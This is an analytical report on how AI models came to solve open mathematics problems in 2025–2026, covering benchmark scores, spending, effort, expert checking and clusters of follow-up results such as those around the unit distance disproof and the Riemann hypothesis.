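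The index is a less reliable guide to results on any particular list of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash have almost identical scores, 154.6 and 154.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 9% of the OEIS conjectures and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. The models ran in different agents, which may explain the gap. If so, we can't tell from a model's general ability alone which problems it can solve.

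### How large the steps have been

A large burst can come from a small step in ability, so the number of solutions doesn't show whether the new model was exceptional. A discontinuity is a gain equal to years of progress at the previous rate. We can measure the gain in years by dividing the distance between the new model's score and the trend line by the usual yearly rise.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With earlier models, it rose by 6 points a year. Between September 2024 and June 2026, new models raised the record in twelve small steps, one every 53 days on average. The average step was 2.2 points, or about two months of progress.

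If larger steps bring more problems within reach, counts in the Erdős catalogue should be higher after those steps. Epoch AI's data include the release date and gain for each record.

| Record-setting model | Release date | Gain over the previous record | Erdős problems marked resolved in that month and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 2.0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 1.2 | 16 |
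| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 2.3 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 3.2 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0.8 | 15 |

The two releases with the smallest gains also have the two lowest counts, and the correlation is about 0.76. With only five releases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven, and the two-month windows overlap. GPT-5.6 also does not fit the pattern. It came out on 9 July without setting a record on the index, yet the Erdős count rose from 3 in June to 12 in July.

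GPT-6 Astra was an ordinary step by this measure. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives it a score of 166, and the trend line was at 165.3 on its release day, so Astra was less than three weeks ahead of the trend. It scored higher on Epoch AI's separate mathematics index, setting a record of 170. If that index rises as fast as the general one, Astra's mathematics score was about four months ahead of the general trend.

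Claude Fable 5.2 was further ahead. It set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to 12 November, gives 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The new model was about six points above the line, or five months ahead, and just below the interval's upper limit.

Five months may be an overestimate, because the scale seems to have changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gives Astra a score of 169 instead of 166. On that scale, Fable 5.2 scored five points higher than Astra 67 days later, compared with the two and a half or so expected at the usual rate. The extra gain equals only about two months of progress at that rate.

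OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, came closest to a discontinuity in this record. It scored six points more than the previous record-holder, o1-mini, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the old rate. No burst of solved problems followed, and the first result in the VibeMathed database dates from July 2025, seven months later. Under the threshold model, we'd expect this if o1 was still too weak for almost every open problem. Astra's gain was much smaller, but by then many problems were just above the level that earlier models had reached.

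These comparisons depend on which companies and tests one includes. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the rate of improvement doubled once for OpenAI's models, in 2024, and once for Anthropic's, in late 2025. If so, the leading score has kept rising partly because a second company sped up after the first. An earlier Epoch AI report found no acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on one of its four measures, a set of coding tasks that allowed only five submissions and no outside tools. An index point may not represent the same amount of ability at 170 as at 130, so "months ahead" is a rough unit.

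### The fall in pretraining loss

Another measure shows a much larger change in 2026. During pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token of a text. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, these predictions can be scored by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. This average is the model's loss, and lower is better.

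*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures in a report for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

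Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Measured in years of progress, this is a huge break, though it is spread over several models. But the old trend was almost flat, so any real improvement equals years of progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

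The models had improved a great deal in those years in ways that this measure doesn't capture. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

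It is also unclear whether the faster fall will last. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, 2026 was a year of catching up, and later steps should be smaller. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that other explanations should have to do better. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

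Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a change corresponding to the sharp change in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note of 5 December in which METR suggested that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use additional output. If this hypothesis is right, two models with the same loss could differ greatly in which mathematics problems they can solve, since a model may write millions of tokens on one problem.

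Even with reliable loss figures, we wouldn't know how low a model's loss must be for it to solve a particular problem. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster who knew the next model's loss in advance still wouldn't know whether it was low enough for the model to settle the sunflower conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about families of sets.

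### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, a list of 68 problems chosen by Bloom, is the cleanest comparison of models on open problems. Most of these problems had received a lot of attention in recent decades. Bloom had previously criticised using his whole catalogue as a benchmark, and he admits that his selection for this one is subjective and leans towards his own interests.

Each entry is a conjecture written in Lean, and a model solves it by proving or disproving it. This avoids a problem with benchmarks that ask for an object, such as a graph with some property, since the object may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the entries in its other benchmark of open problems are unsolvable for that reason.

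The 68 entries cover 65 catalogue problems. One of these asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate entry for each. Apart from these three entries, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to choose problems that would not immediately settle one another. But seven problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single insight might settle all seven and raise the score by ten percentage points, though Adamczewski and Bloom would find that surprising.

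Five models made one attempt at each entry, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

| Model | Capabilities index, September 2026 | Solved out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 166 | 2 (3%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | 0 |

Astra also disproved Problem 1 in this run, which would have brought its score to three, but Epoch AI left the result out because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. OpenAI had not announced those prices when the tests took place, so Epoch AI initially charged Astra's work at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. The actual prices were about twice as high, so the failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. The correction is imperfect because Astra could see its remaining budget during the run, and it might have worked differently if that figure had been correct.

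An increase from zero solutions to two is very weak evidence of how much better Astra is. If all five models were equally good, both solutions would come from the same model about one time in five. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would solve none of the 68 about 13% of the time. A score of zero is compatible with any true success rate up to about 4%, and Astra's true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%.

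The evidence about the two problems is better. Epoch AI ran Astra six times on Problem 74 and four times on Problem 126, and it succeeded every time. The other four models tried each problem once, and all eight attempts failed. If each of those attempts had a 50% chance of success, the probability of eight failures would be 1 in 256. So the two problems are probably within Astra's ability but beyond that of at least some of the other models. We can't tell how large the gap in ability is, or how many more problems another improvement of the same size would make solvable.

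The 17 problems that Epoch AI listed as solved by 29 October 2026 include solutions from its additional attempts and from outsiders, with any model or none, any budget and any number of tries. They therefore don't show that the share solved rose from 3% to 25% between one model and the next. OpenAI's October model solved many of them and was stronger than Astra, but OpenAI also used a different procedure. To measure the difference between the two models, someone would have to give the newer one a single attempt at each problem for $300.

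The published solutions will make later comparisons harder. No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October had training data from after June 2026, so none could have learned the answers, but later models might. Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before a model's training data ends, but if it dropped all 17, the remaining 51 would probably be harder on average. A new model could then score lower than it would on the original list.

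### Complete proofs and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers argued about sudden jumps in ability before AI began solving open problems. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. In arithmetic, for example, a test that accepts only a completely correct answer gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. When they scored answers by how close they were to correct, performance improved smoothly as models got larger.

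The same arithmetic applies to proofs. The table extends Epoch AI's example of a ten-step proof to models that are more reliable at each step.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of a complete proof |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

As a model gets steadily better at the individual steps of a proof, complete proofs go from almost impossible to fairly common. If many problems need proofs of similar length, the model will become able to solve them at about the same time, even though it improved gradually.

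In 2023 one could remove the jump by choosing a score that gave partial credit. That response is less convincing for research mathematics, because a mathematician needs a complete proof. An argument with nine correct steps and one false one doesn't settle a conjecture, so the jump in solved problems is real even if the ability behind it rose smoothly. The 2023 criticism still applies to anyone who infers from the burst that the model's ability rose suddenly.

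FrontierMath Erdős is stricter still, since even a correct argument scores nothing without a complete Lean proof. A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians might accept that as a sufficient answer for now. Adamczewski and Bloom say that, for such reasons, the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. A jump on this benchmark could therefore come from better Lean writing, with no change in the model's mathematical ideas.

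Human grading can capture more of the range between failure and success. In the second round of First Proof, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 proofs by four AI systems and could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. But the judgments are subjective, and referees have to repeat the work for every new system.

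Partial results could also show that a burst is coming. For 27% of the problems in OpenAI's October release, the model solved only special cases. If the threshold account is right, the next model should fully solve a larger share of these than of the problems on which the first model made no progress. OpenAI could test this by running its next model on all of the roughly 4,000 problems.

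## How effort and spending change the rate of results

People try models on the problems that interest them, when they have the time and money. A surge of attempts can therefore cause a burst of results even when the model hasn't changed, and a pause can begin because people stop trying. The threshold account leaves out these effects because it assumes that people try each new model on the whole list as soon as it arrives.

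Suppose 50 people each make 20 attempts a month on a very long list of problems. Each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, and experts can confirm up to 12 proofs a month. In the table, one input changes at a time and the model stays the same.

| Change | Attempts | Correct proofs | Proofs confirmed that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Half the people leave | 500 | 5 | 5 |
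| Everyone tries twice as often | 2,000 | 20 | 12 |
| A better agent setup doubles the success rate | 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| Experts have half as much time | 1,000 | 10 | 6 |

An outsider who saw only the last column couldn't tell extra attempts from a better setup, and would underestimate the effect of both. The eight unconfirmed proofs also carry over to the next month, so the experts could confirm another 12 then even if half the people had left.

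Spending per attempt also matters, and running more attempts isn't a substitute for it. If a model needs two days to work out a proof, a hundred two-hour runs may never find it.

### What more money bought on the hard Erdős problems

Epoch AI's work with GPT-6 Astra shows what extra spending can do, because the model stayed the same throughout. Epoch AI's benchmark run on Bloom's 68 hard problems solved two. It then made further attempts with larger budgets and some changes to the agent setup. These attempts raised total spending from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000 and the number of problems solved at least once to five. Adamczewski and Bloom list every success.

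| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 between them, or 2% of the total. Nearly all the money went on attempts that found nothing.

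Returns fell faster than the headline figures would lead a reader to think. The $20,000 appears to count each attempt only up to its $300 limit. Epoch AI had metered Astra at the wrong prices, so the failed attempts really cost about $550 each, and the first run about $37,000. That run also disproved Problem 1, at a cost slightly too high for the result to count. With the corrected costs and Problem 1 included, the first run solved three problems at about $12,000 each, and the next $180,000 or so of spending produced two more solutions at about $90,000 each.

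A spending limit can also hide how many problems a model is able to solve. With a limit of $100 per attempt, only two of the 14 successes would have stayed within budget, both on Problem 74. Astra would have solved two problems with a limit of $300, four with $500, and all five with $700. These are rough estimates, since Astra might have worked differently with a tighter limit.

Some gains come without a bigger budget. Astra's first run on Problem 548 cost more than $500 and failed. Another attempt succeeded for $363, so a fresh start helped, or possibly a change in the setup. Fresh starts can lead a model to different approaches. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought there were three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of Problem 74, and three among the four proofs of Problem 126.

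Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, and all of them failed. These 56 are the problems that Astra never solved, so the attempts on them are failures by definition and don't show that the success rate is close to zero.

Suppose that 20 problems each have a 10% chance of being solved per attempt, and someone tries each three times. About five will be solved. The other 15 or so will have about 44 failed attempts between them, and it would be a mistake to conclude from those failures that each attempt had less than a 10% chance. It would be the opposite mistake to treat 14 successes in 20 attempts on solved problems as a 70% success rate.

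The first run avoids both mistakes because it included one attempt at every problem. Its results include the early failures on Problems 548 and 571 as well as the successes. Counting Problem 1, the run solved three of 68 problems, about 4%, and each attempt cost up to $572.

Astra may still be able to solve some of the 56. If the chance of solving a problem is one in three per attempt, as the record for 548 and 571 suggests, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. Since Astra solved two such problems, we'd expect roughly one more among the failures. There could be many more with a one-in-twenty chance, and solving them would take far more than three attempts each.

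### The first solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI has another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Most require a concrete object or an algorithm as the answer, so a computer program can check it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a pilot version with 14 problems in January 2026. At that point, Epoch AI had tried the problems only by typing prompts into the web versions of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could usually solve easier variants with known answers, but on the real problems they sometimes identified the question as open and gave up.

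The first solution came in March. Will Brian of UNC Charlotte had contributed the problem, a conjecture about hypergraphs from his 2019 paper with Paul Larson. Hypergraphs are networks whose links can join more than two points, and the task was to build larger ones than any known construction while avoiding a certain pattern. Brian thought five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried it and that an expert would need one to three months. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Barreto and Price, the pair behind the Problem 728 solution, with first getting an answer from GPT-5.4 Pro. Another user, Geby Jaff, got one soon afterwards.

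GPT-5.4 Pro had come out on 5 March, so it looks as if a new model solved a problem that its predecessors couldn't. But Epoch AI then finished a proper agent setup and ran six models on the problem four times each, with the results reported in its *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 |
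| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 0 of 4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both came out in February, so for the last few weeks the problem remained unsolved because nobody had made a good attempt with a model that was already available. GPT-5.4 Pro didn't solve it immediately either. According to the blog Garry's List, the model solved none of the open problems when first evaluated on them.

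Before February, progress probably had to wait for a better model, though the evidence is thin. Three older models each failed all four of their runs. A model with a 25% chance of success per run, Opus 4.6's success rate, would fail four times in a row 32% of the time, so four failures by one model are weak evidence. If all three older models had had that chance, all 12 runs would have failed only about 3% of the time. The older models may still have had a smaller chance, which more runs would have revealed.

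However, Epoch AI didn't check whether the other successful models could write a full proof of the general result, as GPT-5.4 Pro had. It also removed the problem from the benchmark on 31 July because it decided the problem had never been notable enough. A problem like this could more plausibly go untried for a few weeks after a model's release than a famous one, which many people try on the first day.

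The benchmark's later tally depends on how one divides the credit. Epoch AI expanded the list to 50 problems on 31 July. In its log of changes, Epoch AI recorded two prominent solutions in August:

- A team of human mathematicians using AI found a polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M23, which mathematicians had long sought. Epoch AI credited this to humans, because one of the team said there was no sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.
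- Three people and Claude built a Hadamard matrix of order 668. Epoch AI provisionally credited this to AI.

On 16 September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people solved by directing AI and probably couldn't have solved without it, and applied the label to several entries. Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions when there are only two categories. A chart of AI solutions could therefore jump in September because of relabelling, even if no new problems were solved that month.

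One more problem on the list may have been solved since. It amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and GeekRadar reported in December that an internal OpenAI model had done this, in papers dated 4 December. The result may count only if the proof yields an example that the checking program can handle.

This tally reflects modest effort. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the usual test as four runs per problem, each with at most a million output tokens. At Astra's public price of about $50 per million, that is at most about $50 a run, or $200 a problem. Most of Astra's successes on the hard Erdős problems cost more than $150 for a single attempt. A blank entry in the tally is therefore weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. Outsiders can also no longer see how many attempts were made on that problem, because Epoch AI stopped displaying failures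 on 27 June.

### Ten thousand agents, or one

OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came from a much larger effort. A group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI says the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. All the problems OpenAI tried in the same effort used about 300 billion tokens in total, which Willison prices at $15 million at Astra's public rates. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives gave.

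OpenAI first spread its agents over all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved one of the easier problems, a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on.

This decision changed which problems got a serious attempt. More than half of the tokens, worth about $8.5 million, went on problems other than Navier–Stokes. In September, OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem. We can't infer that those problems were too hard for the model, because the staff had cut the attempts short.

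Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, suggests that the breakthrough may have been in scale, with AI becoming a huge research workforce rather than a mathematical genius. OpenAI hasn't published the runs that would settle this, such as the same model with 100 agents or Astra with 10,000. A hundred agents were enough to solve the easier problem, a hard question about fluids, which counts somewhat against Awan's reading. But if each further doubling of the agents had added nothing, OpenAI would have wasted most of the money it spent.

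The October results took far fewer tokens, very roughly 1 million to 20 million each, which Leech and colleagues say rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. The Navier–Stokes group used about 13 million tokens per agent, so a typical agent did about as much work as the model did on one October result. But thousands of these agents worked on the same problem and shared what they found.

If the failed October attempts cost as much as the successful ones, at $100 to $1,000 each, then trying all 4,000 or so problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is less than the cost of the Navier–Stokes run at Astra's prices. For similar money, a company can get hundreds of results or one very famous one. If it switches from the first strategy to the second, its monthly count of results will fall sharply even though its models and budget haven't changed.

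The $2,000 estimate for the ten August solutions excludes the cost of failed attempts, so outsiders can't infer much from it about what the next solution would cost. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged the company had also tried other major problems without success.

### How many people are trying

Nobody counts attempts across mathematics, but the share of papers that mention AI gives some idea of how many mathematicians are using it. Epoch AI found that 4% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged AI use in April 2026 and 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Jin and colleagues separately counted papers with substantive AI use and found a daily rate about nine times as high in August as in April.

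A sixfold rise in users in four months is much faster than the rise in any general measure of the models' ability. If the new users were as active and successful as the old ones, this rise alone could produce a large increase in solved problems. But they may not have been, since someone who only asks a model to check a lemma counts as a user without attempting an open problem.

Another difficulty is that mathematicians may have felt freer, or more obliged, to disclose their use of AI after the famous results of the summer. There is also a little evidence that work habits changed. METR's *Q* (2026) reports that arXiv submissions in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, after averaging 368 a month in 2025. Willingness to disclose can't explain that rise, but better models could, by helping the same people write more papers.

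The monthly count in the Erdős series fell from 22 in April to 5 in August while the share of mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose sixfold, so a general decline in AI use doesn't explain the pauses in the series. People may still have been putting less effort into the Erdős list. By then there were many more places to try a good model, and the hobbyists who had produced most of the early Erdős solutions could have moved to any of them.

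METR compares mathematics with other fields where people use the same models. Reports of security flaws rose much more sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. METR suggests that heavy spending on the search could alone explain the sharper rise, and notes that Anthropic had pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws. Another possible explanation is that models find flaws more easily than proofs.

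However, more effort and spending produce more results only where the models have some chance of success. METR found no clear acceleration in public records for making algorithms faster, such as a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Although competitors had used a lot of tokens on that contest, AI's share of the total improvement was fairly small.

### Expert time

Some of the most impressive results seem to have started with prompts that took hardly any expertise to write. METR quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. But METR warns that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

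Choosing problems well can raise the success rate without any change to the model. An expert may know which questions few people have tried, or which ones a recent technique might settle. A good list lets many amateurs use that knowledge, as Bloom's catalogue did. Once they have tried the promising entries, the number of new results may drop until somebody finds more problems to add.

Checking is often the tighter limit on the rate of results. In the second round of First Proof, two or three referees read each of 39 proofs, so ten problems required between 78 and 117 reports. Google DeepMind's winter sweep of the Erdős problems needed 200 expert verdicts to find 13 correct answers to the intended questions, or about 15 verdicts for each. If the model's prose had been more reliable, the same experts could have confirmed several times as many solutions.

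Lean removes much of this work where it can be used, and so do the checking programs in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Spending on computers can then replace expert time, which is much harder to increase quickly. The next burst in a field may therefore begin when someone writes the missing definitions in Lean, even if models could already do the mathematics months earlier.

Experts can also direct the work as it happens. One member of the M23 team said some of the most important decisions were "clearly mathematical judgments" by the human collaborators. A team like that can probably work on only a few problems at a time, however cheap tokens become.

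### Rerunning older models

To separate effort from ability, researchers could give an older model the problems that newer models have since solved. They would use only problems whose solutions appeared after the older model's training data ended, and block web access so that it couldn't look up the answers. If the older model solved many of them, those problems had gone unsolved for lack of an attempt. If it solved none after a serious effort, a better model was probably necessary.

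A single failure per problem wouldn't be enough. With 15 problems, ten attempts at each and a limit of $300 per attempt, the test would cost up to $45,000. If the model had a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it should solve about ten of the 15. If all 150 attempts failed, that would rule out a uniform success rate above about 2% per attempt. It wouldn't rule out a success with 10,000 agents, so the result would hold only for budgets roughly the size of the test's.

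Researchers should give the newer model the same test, because it may have solved some of the problems by luck, as Astra may have done with Problem 548, and could fail at them on a second try. Without that comparison, they might blame the older model for failures that the newer one would repeat. They should also run both models in both the old and the new agent setups, so that they don't mistake an improvement in the setup for an improvement in the model.

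Choosing solved problems introduces its own bias, because the testers know that a solution exists and often whether it is a proof or a counterexample. They would have to keep this out of the prompt. They should also accept proofs in ordinary prose, because an older model might find the right idea but use up its budget writing it in Lean.

Epoch AI's benchmark run is a small version of this test. The four models other than Astra each tried all 68 hard Erdős problems once, including the 17 that people or machines had solved by 29 October. They had no web access, and their training data ended too early to include the solutions. All their attempts at those 17 failed.

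For one model, 17 failures rule out an average success rate above about 16%. This is fairly good evidence that the hard problems weren't unsolved merely because nobody had spent $300 on each. It doesn't show whether ten or a hundred attempts would have worked, and the Lean requirement may have prevented some solutions. The hypergraph problem was different, at least for its last few weeks, so the relative importance of effort and ability probably depends on how many people have already tried a problem.

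OpenAI (2026) ran a similar test with the unit distance conjecture. After checking the proof, researchers at the company measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. Developers are in the best position to run such tests because they have the old models and the records of earlier attempts. Outsiders have less time to run them. When Epoch AI tried to find the first model capable of solving the hypergraph problem, it couldn't test Gemini 3 Pro because Google had already retired it.

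## How one result sets off others

A recent result can help people solve more problems this month than last, even with the same models and budget. It may contain a technique that also works on related problems. Sometimes the news alone is enough, because others learn that a problem is solvable and whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

Statisticians call a process self-exciting if each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as when an earthquake triggers aftershocks. Suppose each result sets off b others on average, where b is below 1. Those set off b² more, and so on, so the average cluster has 1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) results, including the first.

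| b | Average cluster | Chance that a result sets off nothing | Dispersion ratio of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 25 |

The last two columns assume that the number of direct follow-ups has a Poisson distribution. The dispersion ratio, 1/(1 − b)², also assumes that the follow-ups arrive quickly compared with the counting period.

Clusters vary widely in size. At b = 0.8, nearly half contain a single result, but about one in eight contains ten or more. The record would show scattered results, then a burst, then a pause once the cluster had died out, even if models and spending stayed the same.

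In the long run, follow-ups make up a share b of all events. For this process alone to produce the Erdős series' dispersion ratio of 5.9, b would have to be at least 0.59, which means at least about three in five solutions were follow-ups. That is hard to believe, because most of the early AI solutions used known methods and gave other people little to reuse. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved Problem 1196 in a new way, Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* said the approach might have broader uses, "something hard to find" among recent AI results.

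A cluster of follow-up results is easier to notice when the results arrive quickly. Five results in a month look like a burst, but the same five spread over ten years look like steady progress. AI could therefore make progress in mathematics more uneven just by shortening the time people need to exploit a new idea, even if each idea led to no more results than before.

### The unit distance disproof

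In 1946 Erdős obtained many unit distances by placing points in a grid. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Noga Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, explains that one can derive this grid from the number system made by adding the square root of −1 to the fractions. Such systems are called number fields, and OpenAI's model used an infinite series of larger ones. According to The Decoder's summary of an account by the mathematician Will Sawin, changing the scale within one number field leads back to Erdős's bound, whereas the model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer field at each step.

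The construction gives fewer unit distances as a quantity called the field's root discriminant rises, so it needs ever larger fields in which that quantity stays bounded. Mathematicians already knew how to build such fields. Using number fields to look for counterexamples wasn't entirely new either, but perhaps most experts believed the conjecture and so had little reason to try.

Within a few days of the disproof, related techniques solved other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine, and within weeks people had substantially improved the result itself. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), posted before the end of May, cites both OpenAI's announcement and the paper by Alon and colleagues, so it clearly built on the disproof. The evidence that the disproof led to the other solutions is less direct, but coincidence is unlikely because they used related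 techniques and came only days later.

One later result may have been independent. Shurui Liu writes that, days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported a slightly weaker disproof by its model Claude Mythos. Even if the model never saw OpenAI's argument, the news could have helped, because anyone who knew the conjecture was false could ask for a counterexample from the start. But if Anthropic's run began before 20 May, the second disproof is separate evidence that more than one company's models could by then solve the problem.

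This cluster does not appear in the Erdős catalogue because a better bound for a problem already marked as resolved does not add to the monthly count. That count fell from 19 in May to 3 in June.

### From a zero-free strip to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October theorem that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 had consequences as soon as it was proved, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whose techniques contributed to the proof, says that most consequences of the hypothesis already follow from a result of this kind. Some follow-ups appeared in the same release, where Leech and colleagues found four other papers that cite the theorem.

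Other people soon lowered the 7/8 bound. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps OpenAI's exact formulas and starts from 7/8, then uses each improved bound to obtain the next. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, helped with the search. A second October paper, *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), also improves on 7/8 (0.875), but its bound is still above 0.87.

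The clearest example of this dependence is *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), which states the 7/8 theorem as an assumption and identifies the one point where the argument uses it. The constant Λ is zero or less exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The best bound without the theorem was 0.2. A November paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), cites two OpenAI preprints and reaches a much weaker boundary, 599/600, using a different number field.

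Counting each of these papers as a solved problem would count one advance five times. Most of their results were also soon superseded, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November replaced every such bound for the zeta function with the best possible one.

It is harder to say whether that proof depended on the October release. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, the day of the release, to 16 November. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proved a similar hypothesis for curves over finite fields by using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same points. This repeated vanishing has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude's idea was to imitate it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

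Alpöge says he recognised a version of Stepanov's method, without the repeated vanishing, in OpenAI's release. That version appeared in a separate argument about Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and the argument's result was weaker than the 7/8 theorem. The release seems to have given him an idea, but he and Claude still had to work for six weeks and draw on many other parts of number theory.

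In August, a member of Anthropic's staff had already asked Claude to attempt the full Riemann hypothesis. Claude obtained a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. This probably started a smaller chain of results, which *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites. In September, Lamzouri published a "new proof" that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places them all, and in October Knausgård raised the proven share to 67.35%.

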